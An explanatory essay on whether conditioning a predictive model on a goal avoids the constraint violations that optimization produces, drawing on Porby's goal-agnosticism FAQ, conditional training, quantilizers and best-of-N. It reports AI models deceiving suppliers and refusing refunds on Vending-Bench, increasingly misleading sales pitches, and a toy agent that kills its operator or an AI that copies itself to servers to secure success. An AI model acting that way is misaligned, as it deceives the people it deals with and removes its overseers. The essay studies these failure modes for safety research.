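# Whether a predictive prior supplies the constraints that a stated goal leaves out

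## Stated goals, unstated constraints and predictive models

A person who states a goal relies on the listener to supply the constraints. For example, a manager who asks sales staff for higher sales next quarter also wants nobody to forge an order, threaten a customer or work a colleague to exhaustion, and would be alarmed to learn that anyone thought these were open questions. The manager does not state these constraints and could not list them all, because the list has no natural end, but experienced staff seldom need to be told.

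The manager's stated condition, that sales exceed last quarter's, is the *target*. Anything the manager wants but did not mention is an *unstated constraint*. A *violation* is an outcome that meets the target but breaks an unstated constraint, such as a rise in sales that comes from recording fake customers.

People given a goal do not always supply the constraints it leaves out. When Wells Fargo agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion over its sales practices, the US Department of Justice blamed "onerous sales goals" and management pressure for leading thousands of the bank's employees to commit fraud and identity theft and to falsify bank records. Between 2002 and 2016, some of them forged customers' signatures to open accounts the customers had never authorized, and these accounts still counted as sales.

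AI systems now receive goals of this kind. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", so its treatment of suppliers and customers does not directly affect its score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in this test Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds. But a model could do very well in this test without deceiving anybody, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and never lied, according to Andon Labs.

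One proposal for supplying the missing constraints uses a system that has learned what ordinary quarters look like. The manager asks it for a realistic quarter in which sales grew, rather than telling it to raise sales, and then reads off what the staff did in that quarter. Would what the system has learned about normal sales growth supply the constraints without anyone having to list them?

### Predictive models and their priors

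A *predictive model* is a system trained to give probabilities for what will be observed. For example, a weather model might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. It can generate whole passages by repeatedly drawing a token according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. Training adjusts the model, over a very large body of text, to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. A model that predicts business reports well must therefore capture a good deal about business, such as the fact that growth of 3% is more common than growth of 300%.

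How much of the world such a model captures is disputed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a large language model is plausibly a predictive model of the world, and not just of text. It compares the training data to the output of a camera. People write about some of what happens, part of that writing reaches the internet, and a company collects and filters part of that. The model predicts the resulting text. Since what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, predicting an author well requires some model of those surroundings, with more detail close to the author and less further away. The paper also lists rival accounts of what a language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent pursuing its own aims. The proposal about the realistic quarter relies on the predictive account being roughly right.

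The *prior* is the set of probabilities that a predictive model gives to outcomes before anyone imposes a target. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a state of belief before new evidence arrives. In the manager's case, the prior gives a probability to each way the next quarter could go. Forgery is included, with whatever probability the model gives it, because the prior is a forecast from which nobody has removed the undesirable outcomes.

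### Conditioning and optimization

Suppose, to keep things small, that the prior holds only seven possible quarters, which the table ranks by sales.

| Change in sales | What happens in the quarter | How likely beforehand | After imposing the target "sales grew" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +40% | Staff forge orders in customers' names | Very unlikely | Stays |
| +12% | Managers threaten anyone who misses quota, and three people break down | Unlikely | Stays |
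| +6% | A new product catches on | Fairly likely | Stays |
| +3% | A spring promotion does its job | Likely | Stays |
| 0% | Nothing much changes | Likely | Struck out |
| −4% | A competitor opens across the street | Fairly likely | Struck out |
| −7% | Staff forge orders and customers return the goods | Very unlikely | Struck out |

*Conditioning* on growth removes the last three rows, leaves the relative probabilities of the other four unchanged, and draws one of the four at random according to those probabilities. If the spring promotion was ten times as likely as the threats before the removal, it still is afterwards. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) defines the operation for text in the same way, and treats the preserved proportions as what distinguishes it from the many other procedures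 that produce a text meeting a condition.

In the table, the 3% quarter satisfies the target as fully as the 40% quarter, because conditioning depends only on whether sales grew, not on how much. The first row also remains after conditioning, because forged orders meet the target and the manager never mentioned forgery. The manager is protected from forgery only to the extent that it was improbable before conditioning.

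*Optimization* means choosing the action or outcome that scores highest on the target, however improbable it was beforehand. Applied to the table, it selects the top row, which here contains forgery. If the top row contained a wildly popular product, optimization would select that instead, because the third column doesn't affect the choice.

Conditioning on a target also changes what one should believe about the events that led to it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of buried treasure: learning that somebody will dig it up in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that it was already in the ground there yesterday. Similarly, once the manager stipulates growth, everything that tends to precede growth becomes more probable, including both a good product and forged orders. How much more probable each becomes depends on what the model knows. In another of their examples, a model has to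 explain why Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him may infer that he went home to his family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area may infer an earthquake from the same fact.

A language model has access only to text about sales, so the manager can condition on a report that sales grew but not directly on the growth. Hubinger and colleagues call a condition on what someone would see or record an *observation conditional*. Strictly, the first column of the table should read "reported change in sales". If sales did not grow in some quarter but a dishonest accountant reported that they did, that quarter would not be struck out.

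### The forms that conditioning takes

In practice, people find the surviving rows without writing out a table of every possible quarter. They use several methods, some exact and some approximate.

The prompt is the most familiar way to condition a predictive model. A user who types the opening of a quarterly report, including a line stating that sales rose, asks the model for a continuation that fits a world in which that opening exists. Even a very short prompt greatly narrows the likely continuations. Porby's *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism", meaning a system's lack of any goals of its own for the outside world, gives the example of a few lines of chat about a professor who turned down a student's laser gun for a science fair. A model trained only to predict text will most likely continue with more talk about the laser gun. It will hardly ever reveal that one of the speakers is a prairie dog,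 though nothing in the prompt rules that out.

A second method is to label the training text with ratings. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small language models on documents in which each sentence or line was preceded by a "good" or "bad" marker, assigned according to an automatic score. They then generated text by prompting the models with the "good" marker. In the experiment on offensive language, the output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. The offensive sentences stayed in the training data, so the model learned what they look like and which marker goes with them.

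*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea on a far larger scale, to models some of which had already processed 18 trillion tokens. Another language model grades each document on five levels from low to high, or writes a critique of a sentence or two, and the grade or critique is placed before the document. A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with grades on part of its data, averaged 48.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for the same model trained without grades. In a related experiment, which continued the training of an existing model, the gain almost disappeared when the researchers left out the grade when using the model, which suggests that conditioning on the grade caused the gain. However, the researchers aimed to improve mathematics and code, and the result provides little evidence about constraints that the graders didn't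 score.

For systems that act, the rating can be a number. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a sequence model on records of past behavior in games and simulated robots. Each step in a record was labeled with its "return", the total reward still to come. To use the model, they specified the return they wanted, and it generated actions to match. In a small demonstration, the records contained only random walks through a network of points, yet conditioning on the highest possible return produced shortest paths. Conditioning on the highest available return is close to maximizing it, because little besides the highest-scoring behavior meets the condition.

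The simplest method is rejection sampling, which generates samples from the model and discards those that miss the target until one passes. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the accepted samples correctly follow the model's conditional distribution, but that there is no limit on how many failures may come first. In one of its examples, the target was a text that obeyed a particular formal grammar, and 2 of 500 samples passed. The average number of attempts is one divided by the target's prior probability, so a target with a prior probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand attempts.

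Because this takes so much computation, it is tempting to block forbidden tokens one at a time as the model writes instead. Lipkin and colleagues explain why this can give different results from conditioning. Suppose no word may have more than five letters, and the model begins a sentence about the cost of "a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every word so far obeys the rule, but no sensible continuation does. Filtering whole sentences would discard this one, whereas blocking tokens forces the model to finish it, possibly producing a sentence to which it would otherwise have given almost no probability. The difference matters to the manager because a quarter generated this way could meet the target at every step and still be nothing like a realistic quarter.

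Hubinger and colleagues count further training as another way to condition the model. This includes reinforcement learning (training on rewards) when it penalizes moving away from the original model.

### What would count as success

The test compares how often forged orders, threats or ruined staff appear in the prior with no target imposed and how often they appear in the quarters that survive the strike-out. Conditioning succeeds if the second rate is at most slightly higher than the first, and fails if it is many times the first. In that case, a manager who asks for growth gets forgery far more often than one who sets no target.

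This standard is relative to the prior. A prior in which forgery is routine could meet it and still produce forged orders for the manager, but the problem would then be in the prior, not the conditioning.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. This amounts to filtering samples for the target "customers prefer this pitch" and then teaching the model to write like the selected pitches. A separate model then checked for pitches that misrepresented the product. Simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original's about 56% of the time, and the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. For the Qwen model, simulated sales barely changed, and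 the misleading share rose from 0.91% to 1.43%.

Llama's figure fits "nearly as rare as before" well enough. Qwen's is harder to judge, because misleading pitches rose by about half a percentage point, which is a relative increase of more than 50%. Honesty was also a stated constraint here, since El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Finally, choosing between two pitches is a mild filter, and a manager who wants the best quarter in ten years strikes out far more of the table.

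## The argument for conditioning on a goal instead of optimizing it

Porby's *FAQ* of October 2023 makes the fullest written case for asking a predictive model for a realistic quarter instead of the best possible one. Porby, who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, answers 38 questions from an imaginary skeptic, using GPT-4 as the example of a capable model. The argument is spread across many of the answers, but it can be arranged as five premises and a conclusion.

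1. People cannot write down everything they want, so any target they state leaves out constraints.
2. An optimizer exploits the omissions, and a stronger optimizer exploits them more.
3. A model that predicts human text well has had to learn the constraints that people leave unsaid.
4. Conditioning the model on a target narrows what it produces but keeps the rest of what it learned, including those constraints.
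5. The model has no aims of its own for the outside world that would push its output toward violations.

Therefore, conditioning on a target will usually give outcomes that meet it and respect the unstated constraints, while optimizing the same target often will not.

### How optimizers use what a goal leaves out

Porby illustrates the trouble with optimization by comparing two ways of rewarding a simulated two-legged figure for moving forward. The sparse reward gives the figure 100 points if it passes a certain line at any time and none otherwise. The dense reward adds or subtracts points for every movement, based on how closely it resembles recordings of people walking, how much energy it uses, which parts of the body touch the ground and how much progress it makes toward the line. If training on the sparse reward succeeds at all, the figure may cross the line by flopping like a fish, or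 through a simulator bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7. The dense reward should produce something recognizable as walking.

Porby's *FAQ* argues that training on text is like the dense reward, because every token supplies a correction. It also has the advantage that nobody has to write down the constraints. An engineer had to think of energy use and ground contact and write them into the walking figure's reward, but the constraints on a business report are already reflected in existing reports, whose writers followed or broke them.

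Porby adds that exploiting a badly stated target makes a system less useful as well as less safe. Anyone who turns a predictive model into a single-minded optimizer will immediately see worse results, so companies will have a commercial reason not to do it. The *FAQ* includes a supporting graph in which exploitation rises with the optimizer's strength and the complexity of its environment, but Porby drew it without data and labels it as made up.

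This commercial argument is weaker than the engineering one. Anyone can see that a figure is flopping like a fish, but Wells Fargo counted unauthorized accounts as sales for years. Someone who reads the score and mistakes a violation for success has no reason to give up optimization.

### What a predictive model has to learn

The third premise rests on how prediction works. A model predicts less accurately when it overlooks relevant context, so training favors whatever extracts more from the text so far. To continue the conversation about the professor and the laser gun, it helps to know how students complain, what science fairs allow and how a friend offers sympathy. The *FAQ* says that a working model of human conversation and ethics also helps with prediction, and that stronger training yields a better one. The model's ability to use context also makes it easy to direct, because it has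 learned to pick up the many implications of a short request.

Porby cites GPT-4's sensible advice on complicated social situations as evidence, and challenges the reader to write down a target that would lead a strong optimizer to give the same advice. Such a target must exist, but Porby doubts that anyone could find it.

The skeptic then raises a harder case, in which a user asks for a really good recipe and the system, searching for the best one, outputs a script that would launch a powerful, uncontrolled AI agent. Porby replies that GPT-4 is already more than capable of distinguishing such a script from a sensible answer to someone who wants to cook dinner.

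That reply conflates two claims. The first is that the model could tell you, if asked, that a recipe should not come with a rogue agent. The second is that its output respects this constraint when nobody asks. The skeptic asked about the second, but Porby's answer addresses the first. The *FAQ* acknowledges in a footnote that producing text that corresponds to an understanding is not the same as using that understanding in practice. Porby responds that fine-tuning (further training on top of prediction) works surprisingly well.

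ChatGPT with GPT-4 was not a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. Its developers had also trained it to behave as a helpful assistant. Porby assumes it was still close enough to a pure predictor to serve as an example. Even if it was, its good behavior could have come from the further training and not from the prior, in which case that behavior is weak evidence about the effects of conditioning alone.

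Information about a constraint doesn't make a model more likely to obey it, either. To predict a dishonest sales manager's emails, a model needs information about the rules against forgery, what an auditor would look for and how people hide it. The same information helps it predict an honest manager's emails. Which kind of email the model writes depends on how probable each is given the request. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that conditioning keeps violations improbable.

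### What conditioning leaves in place

The fourth premise relies on the fact that conditioning leaves relative probabilities unchanged. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay written under Evan Hubinger's guidance, argues that a predictive model, unlike agents and optimizers, does not work from preferences, so its output depends on how likely each outcome was rather than how desirable.

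Porby gives the example of a user who conditions a broad predictive model to continue a chess game at a very high level of skill. A strong enough model will then beat human players. Although the simulated player will appear to want to win, the model keeps the rest of what it learned about chess games, in which people sit at a board, take turns and go home afterwards. According to the *FAQ*, the simulated player is therefore closer to an odd device for reproducing the record of a chess game, and is not a weak version of a machine that cares only about winning. The device infers from the earlier moves how good the next one should be.

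A computer of unlimited power would also win at chess if it searched every possible sequence of actions for the one least likely to end in a loss, with no other consideration. But its search would cover everything that could affect the result, including what happens to the opponent, the building and the electricity supply. The two systems make the same moves but may differ in everything else they do, which is why Porby holds that it matters where a capability comes from.

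The skeptic objects that the predictive model, given the same unlimited power, could also produce the catastrophic sequence of actions. Porby agrees, but a user has to push the predictive model toward the catastrophe, whereas the unlimited search produces it by default.

Conditioning on great skill works well in chess because the records contain an enormous number of strong games, and hardly any were won by poisoning the opponent. The condition therefore leaves poisoning about as rare as it was. Conditioning on reported sales growth is less safe, because some of the quarters with the best reported growth at real companies were fraudulent, and the condition admits them along with the honest ones. The protection depends on the target and on how people have usually met it, so it cannot be inferred merely from the system being a predictor.

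### A predictor without aims of its own

None of this would help if the model had plans of its own and produced realistic quarters only when doing so served those plans. The *FAQ* defines goal agnosticism, the absence of such plans, in two parts. First, a random sample of the system's behavior must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction. By "negligible" Porby means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic fingerprint, which is far below 0.1%. Second, it must be impossible to describe the system as preferring certain states of the world regardless of its input.

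An imaginary machine shows why the definition needs both parts. With its switch in one position, the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. It has no preference that holds in both positions, so it satisfies the second part of the definition, but it is still dangerous. With a language model, the prompt acts as the switch, and Porby suggests picturing 10^500 positions, only one of which makes the model seek the worst outcomes.

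The figure is only illustrative, and random positions are the wrong ones to count because the manager looks for the prompt that gets the most impressive quarter. The skeptic in the *FAQ* raises this point, and Porby's answer relies on the model's ability to infer implicit requirements. The rarity of dangerous behavior across all prompts does little to support the argument once people start choosing prompts for their power.

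Porby argues that training a model to predict varied data would produce a system without fixed aims. In Porby's example, a model learns to predict two players, one of ordinary chess and one of antichess, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. If a preference for losing pieces carries over into the ordinary games, the predictions there get worse and training suppresses the carryover. The model is left with a preference that depends on which game is being played. As the training data grows to include players of other games, at every level of skill, and then novelists, computer programs and logs of physics experiments, the preferences common to all of them shrink to practically nothing.

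*One path to coherence*, an earlier essay by Porby, addresses the worry that such a system is incoherent and might later settle into a goal. In decision theory, an agent is coherent if its choices fit a single utility function, a numerical ranking of how much it values each outcome. An ideal predictor does fit one, but the function ranks the predictor's outputs given its inputs, not states of the world. The predictor will describe somebody making a fortune or losing one, whichever the text implies, without preferring either outcome.

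The essay also considers an agent that prefers state A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no ranking of the three fits its preferences. The agent could drop one of the preferences, or it could treat the whole cycle as the right thing to do in those circumstances, which makes its behavior coherent without changing it. Porby thinks a nearly ideal predictor would most easily do the second, because any new preference about the world would conflict with a great many of its existing conditional behaviors.

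This argument is about an idealized system, and *One path to coherence* leaves open whether ordinary training produces one. Only the underlying predictor lacks aims, so the characters it writes can still have them. The *FAQ* warns that applying strong optimization to a character would probably end badly.

### Whether it matters how a model arrives at an action

The usual alternative to conditioning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Defenders of RLHF can object that the two methods don't really differ, because under either one a useful model produces actions that people expect to have certain effects. Even ordinary text comes from people pursuing goals, so a model that continues it imitates that pursuit from the start.

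The objection is especially strong against training on text marked "good". Suppose a base model writes a hundred answers and raters mark the best five. In those five, the model probably happened to imitate a capable and purposeful writer. Conditioning on the mark then leads the model to imitate the same writer that rewards would have favored.

One reply, made in the *FAQ*, is that training does not push a pure predictor to disguise its inner workings, so long as nobody trains it on measurements of them. Tools for inspecting models then have a better chance of working. Suppose that researchers have a probe, a tool that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it is telling the truth. They reward one model for scoring well on the probe, then train a second model only to copy the first one's answers, until the two give the same answers to everything. The probe would probably still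 rate the first model as more truthful, because that model was trained directly on the probe's score.

This helps whoever inspects the model, but it does not answer the objection about the model's output. If a conditioned model writes a plan that includes forged orders, the manager is no better off for knowing that the model's internal workings are not deceptive. Porby similarly says that when a model runs a strongly deceptive character, the transparency of the underlying machinery would not matter much.

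A second reply is that nothing about imitating human demonstrators would lead a model to produce a harmful action that none of them would take, whereas a search for reward can find harmful methods that nobody had thought of. This is sound, but only for conditions that stay close to what the demonstrators did. A user who asks a predictive model which action leads to some remarkable consequence is again selecting actions by their effects. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to choose a condition that describes conduct, such as "a quarter run the way our best branch manager runs one", or one that describes only a result, such as "a quarter in which sales tripled".

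### Asking for a good rating instead of the best one

A narrower argument for conditioning starts from the fact that raters make mistakes, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what goals predictors have.

Suppose that a model's prior produces 1,000 answers to a question and that ten of them are misleading. Raters give 200 of the answers a score of 8 out of 10, and two of those are misleading. They give only five answers a 10, and three of those are misleading answers that got the score because the rater was fooled. Conditioning on a score of 8 therefore yields a misleading answer 1% of the time, the same as the prior, while conditioning on a score of 10 yields one 60% of the time. Training that maximizes the score favors the same five answers.

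With these invented numbers, conditioning protects the user if honest answers regularly earn the requested score. The protection disappears at the highest scores, because the answers that earn them are a bad sample however they are selected. Conditioning in this way is similar to using a quantilizer, a rule that samples at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution.

In exchange for this protection, a user who asks for an 8 gives up the two honest answers that deserved a 10. Training is also harder, because the model has to learn what text looks like at every rating, not only the best one, and its answers may be weaker as a result. But conditioning keeps the variety of the original distribution, which helps anyone who wants several different drafts to choose from, though variety matters less for a system that acts in the world.

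Porby would not be satisfied with this version. The *FAQ* does not recommend even a quantilizer for a badly specified target, and notes that a humanlike range of actions still includes those of a tireless human psychopath. It advises against writing numerical targets for anything complicated. Instead, it recommends describing the request, letting the model infer the rest, and keeping the optimization gentle enough that people can correct mistakes.

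### An experiment with rated text

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared conditioning with other ways of making a language model follow human preferences. Developers usually trained a model on everything and then added filters or further training. The researchers thought this was too late, because even the best filters missed a large amount of undesirable text and large models are slow to forget what they have learned. They instead brought the preferences into the original training and tried several objectives.

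Conditional training, with the "good" and "bad" markers described earlier, performed best, cutting average toxicity by a factor of about 13 compared with ordinary training. Korbak and colleagues also found that using preferences from the beginning worked much better than the standard practice of adding them after ordinary training, and that the resulting models were less likely to produce bad output when testers tried to provoke it.

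The result supports the argument about unstated constraints less than its size suggests. The researchers scored text for offensiveness, asked the model for text with a good score and got less offensive text. That supports the view that a model can learn to separate kinds of text and produce the requested kind. But offensiveness was the stated condition, and a test of the argument would condition on one thing and measure another, for example by asking for persuasive sales letters and counting the lies. The much larger experiments in *Introspective X Training* have the same limitation.

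Later work on fine-tuning suggests problems that such a test might run into. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune a model with an instruction that explicitly asks for an unwanted trait, so that the trait does not appear when the instruction is removed. The study attributes part of the apparent benefit to the change of prompt between training and testing, though it could not determine how much. A model can tie its behavior to any consistent pattern in the training data, such as a fixed opening instruction or a repeated phrase. Wanted traits sometimes disappeared along with the unwanted ones, and rewording the instruction sometimes brought them back.

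Conditioning on a property therefore also brings in whatever accompanied that property in training. This supports the argument when the accompanying traits are desirable, as with strong chess and ordinary manners. But if a "good" marker happened to accompany flattering text, conditioning on it would produce flattery just as reliably.

### What Porby concedes

Porby grants that a predictive model is dangerous under the wrong condition. The *FAQ* says that if someone trains or conditions a strong predictor to produce only ruinous sequences, "doom will be brought". A model trained to predict one person in all circumstances would not count as goal-agnostic either, because people have wishes about the world and the model would act on them. Porby would treat the core abilities of a strong system of this kind as riskier than nuclear weapons, and offers only access control as protection against misuse.

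Small errors in the request are a subtler problem. Porby expects most attempts to direct such a model to be slightly off target, which would be fatal with a strong optimizer. Without one, there should be room to correct the errors, and simple safeguards become worthwhile, such as several independent monitors that can each halt the system. A reader commented under the *FAQ* that a system without goals might accidentally set off something vast and irreversible, because nothing would motivate it to think through the consequences. Porby replied that this would be human misuse, because the users would have failed to narrow the system down to a character who checks before taking drastic steps.

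Competition also works against the proposal. The *FAQ* acknowledges that a strong process aimed at a given goal will do better at that goal than a process that isn't. *One path to coherence* points out that systems that don't try to preserve themselves or gather resources will lose ground to systems that do. This selection can act on the system built around a model without changing the model itself. For example, someone can place a perfectly indifferent predictor inside a program that repeatedly queries it for the next profitable step, and the combined system then pursues profit.

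Near the end of the *FAQ*, the skeptic doubts that requests for "softer" optimization can be precise enough for a very strong model, and suspects that a vague request might let an extreme optimizer through. Porby has no proof that the skeptic is wrong, but estimates about a 90% chance that the outcome will be closer to the *FAQ*'s expectations than to the skeptic's, assuming AI development takes the course Porby considers most likely.

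## How much a prior can guarantee

Porby's 90% is a personal judgment about how AI development will turn out. For one target and one constraint, elementary probability gives an exact answer from three numbers: how often people break the constraint when nobody has set a target, how often they reach the target when they keep the constraint, and how often they reach it when they break the constraint.

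Let T be the event that a quarter meets the manager's target, and V the event that staff forge orders during the quarter, whether or not it meets the target. P(V) is the prior probability of forgery, and P(V | T) is the probability of forgery given that the quarter meets the target. Conditioning on T keeps only quarters that meet the target, so any forgery in those quarters is a violation.

### The bound and the odds rule

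Conditioning divides the probability of quarters with both forgery and success by the probability of success:

P(V | T) = P(V and T) / P(T)

Quarters with both forgery and success cannot be more common than quarters with forgery, so

P(V | T) ≤ P(V) / P(T)

Conditioning can at most double the rate of forgery if half of all quarters meet the target, but can multiply it by up to 100 if only one quarter in a hundred does. The manager can use this bound without knowing how forgery affects sales. The bound also holds for every constraint the manager forgot, including those nobody has thought of.

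The bound assumes the worst case, in which every forged quarter meets the target. To get the exact rate, write the same formula for quarters without forgery and divide one by the other. P(T) cancels, leaving

P(V | T) / P(not V | T) = [P(V) / P(not V)] × [P(T | V) / P(T | not V)]

The left side is the odds of forgery after conditioning, and the first bracket is the odds beforehand. The second bracket, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a quarter is to meet the target with forgery than without it.

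When a breach has no effect on the target, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If smoking doesn't affect sales, staff who don't smoke in the stockroom in ordinary quarters won't smoke there in quarters of strong growth either. When a breach makes the target less likely, conditioning makes the breach rarer. For example, few quarters of strong growth include a fire that destroys the warehouse. When a breach makes the target ten times as likely, the odds of the breach rise tenfold. Porby's claim that conditioning keeps the rest of what a model learned is therefore exactly right for constraints unrelated to the target, but conditioning weakens other constraints in proportion to how much breaking them helps reach the target.

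### A modest sales target and an extreme one

Suppose that staff forge orders in 1% of quarters. The manager first asks for slight growth, which occurs in 30% of honest quarters and 60% of forged ones. Out of 100,000 quarters, 29,700 honest ones and 600 forged ones meet this goal, so 2.0% of those that meet it are forged.

Then the manager asks for sales to triple. One honest quarter in 10,000 shows tripled sales, compared with 5% of forged quarters. That leaves 990 honest quarters and 5,000 forged ones out of 10 million.

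| | Slight growth | Tripled sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest quarter meets the target | 30% | 0.01% |
| Chance that a forged quarter meets the target | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 500 |
| Overall chance of meeting the target, P(T) | 30.3% | 0.06% |
| Bound on forgery after conditioning | 3.3% | Above 100% |
| Actual rate of forgery after conditioning | 2.0% | 83% |

For the extreme target, the bound comes out at nearly 17. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound says nothing.

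If forged orders produced the highest-scoring quarter, as in the earlier table of seven quarters, an optimizer always picks forgery, whether the manager asked for slight growth or tripled sales. Conditioning lowers the probability of forgery to 2% for slight growth but only to 83% for tripled sales, so asking for more removes most of the protection.

Forgery does not even work well here, since 95% of forged quarters also fail to triple sales. It dominates the survivors because honest quarters fail almost every time. (What else a model might produce when honest successes run out is a separate problem.)

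### Many constraints, many uses and long tasks

Suppose the manager has 50 unstated constraints, and staff have a 0.1% chance of breaking each one in an ordinary quarter. The chance that they break at least one is at most 5%, or 4.9% if the breaches are independent. If quarters with a breach are twice as likely to meet the target as quarters without one, about 9% of the quarters that meet it contain a breach, even though a manager who checked each constraint separately would find that it was rarely broken.

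Repeated use increases the risk faster. With a 2% risk of forgery each time, 100 independent uses have an 87% chance of producing at least one forgery (1 − 0.98^100). Much of this risk comes from the prior rather than the target, because at the original 1%, 100 quarters drawn with no target would include a forgery 63% of the time. If the uses are not independent, perhaps because the model generates the same dishonest branch manager each time, the chance of any forgery is lower, but forgeries occur many at a time.

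A single long task can be worse than many short ones, because some breaches keep helping until the task ends. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) illustrates this with a simple game in which an AI agent has to place N Lego bricks in a row while a human operator is present. On each turn, the agent places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly one with probability 1/4, and otherwise almost always does nothing. With probability 10^−20, it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. Kwa then conditions on the agent finishing the tower.

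If wobbly bricks are harmless, killing the operator helps only by guaranteeing one brick, so the likelihood ratio stays at about 2 however tall the tower is. The operator is safe until the tower needs about 10^20 bricks. Kwa then supposes a clumsy operator who knocks over any tower in which the agent has placed a wobbly brick. Killing him raises the share of turns that go right from a quarter to a half, so the advantage of killing him early roughly doubles with each additional brick. For a tower of 75 bricks, the conditioned agent kills him more than 99% of the time, although the prior probability that it would was less than one in 10^18.

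Kwa found similar growth in several variants, including one where the operator knocks over the tower only some of the time and another where the agent must get through a maze. The game leaves out oversight and any planning by the agent, and Kwa presents it as more interesting than directly worrying. It still shows that the breaches to fear are those that make later success easier. Getting rid of the auditors makes every later forgery easier, for example, while a forged order raises only one quarter's sales. In Kwa's own example, an AI copies itself onto 1,000 servers and has more ways to succeed for as long as the copies run.

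### Quantilizers

The target can also be a rank, such as "this plan is in the top tenth". In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decision rule of this kind, called the quantilizer. It starts from a probability distribution that its users trust, such as how likely a competent employee would be to take each possible action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and samples from them in their original proportions. With q = 1, it imitates the employee. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action that the employee might conceivably take. In effect, it conditions on a target with P(T) = q.

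Taylor proved a version of the bound for costs of any size. Each action has a nonnegative hidden cost c(a), which the score does not include. D(a) is the action's probability in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer.

1. For actions above the cutoff, Q(a) = D(a)/q, because the surviving probabilities have to be divided by q to add up to 1. For actions below the cutoff, Q(a) = 0. An action that straddles the cutoff gets something in between.
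2. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
3. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, so it is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted distribution. According to the summary in MIRI's *New paper*, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

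No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer. If a rule gave some action a probability above D(a)/q, the entire hidden cost might fall on that action and push the expected cost over the limit. A rule that is safe against every possible cost must therefore keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score within those caps because it fills them from the top of the ranking down.

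MIRI also compares the quantilizer with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose expected score is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximizer and hand the task to it, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough score. A quantilizer probably wouldn't do this, as long as people in the trusted distribution hardly ever do.

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But developers routinely use a similar method, best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a language model and returns the one that a second model scores highest. An answer's chance of appearing among N draws is at most N times its chance of appearing in one, so N corresponds to the quantilizer's 1/q. El and Zou's simulated customers chose between two sales pitches, so N was 2 and the share of misleading pitches among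 the winners could at most double. Even Qwen's increase is within that limit, although the limit doesn't cover what a model may later learn from training on the winners.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often a judge would prefer the selected answer to an ordinary one. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if N is well chosen and the scoring model's ratings of typical answers mostly match the judge's. If N is too large, the method starts to pick answers that the scoring model overrates. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalizes answers the original model would rarely give, and they prove that its performance does not get worse as N grows.

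*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers building a quantilizer by prompting a language model to describe how a good person would do a task, sampling many descriptions, and keeping the best. Jermyn concludes that this offers little advantage, because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than the underlying model also makes it more dangerous. A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems with no trusted distribution, not safer than the model they draw from. Jermyn's other objection, that the method needs too many samples, is harder to answer. Choosing the best of a thousand samples provides only about ten bits of selection, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options.

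Another, stronger objection is that a quantilizer amounts to a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to log2(1/q) bits. Suppose q is 1/1,024, which corresponds to ten bits. A strategy that ten bits can specify should turn up about once in 1,024 random strategies, so the quantilizer should do about as well as the best strategy of that length. Conversely, an optimizer with slightly more than ten bits could search a numbered list of random strategies and output the number of one that ranks in the top 1/1,024. Safety researchers had already considered limiting an AI's output and were generally dissatisfied with the idea, so on this view they should be dissatisfied with quantilizers too.

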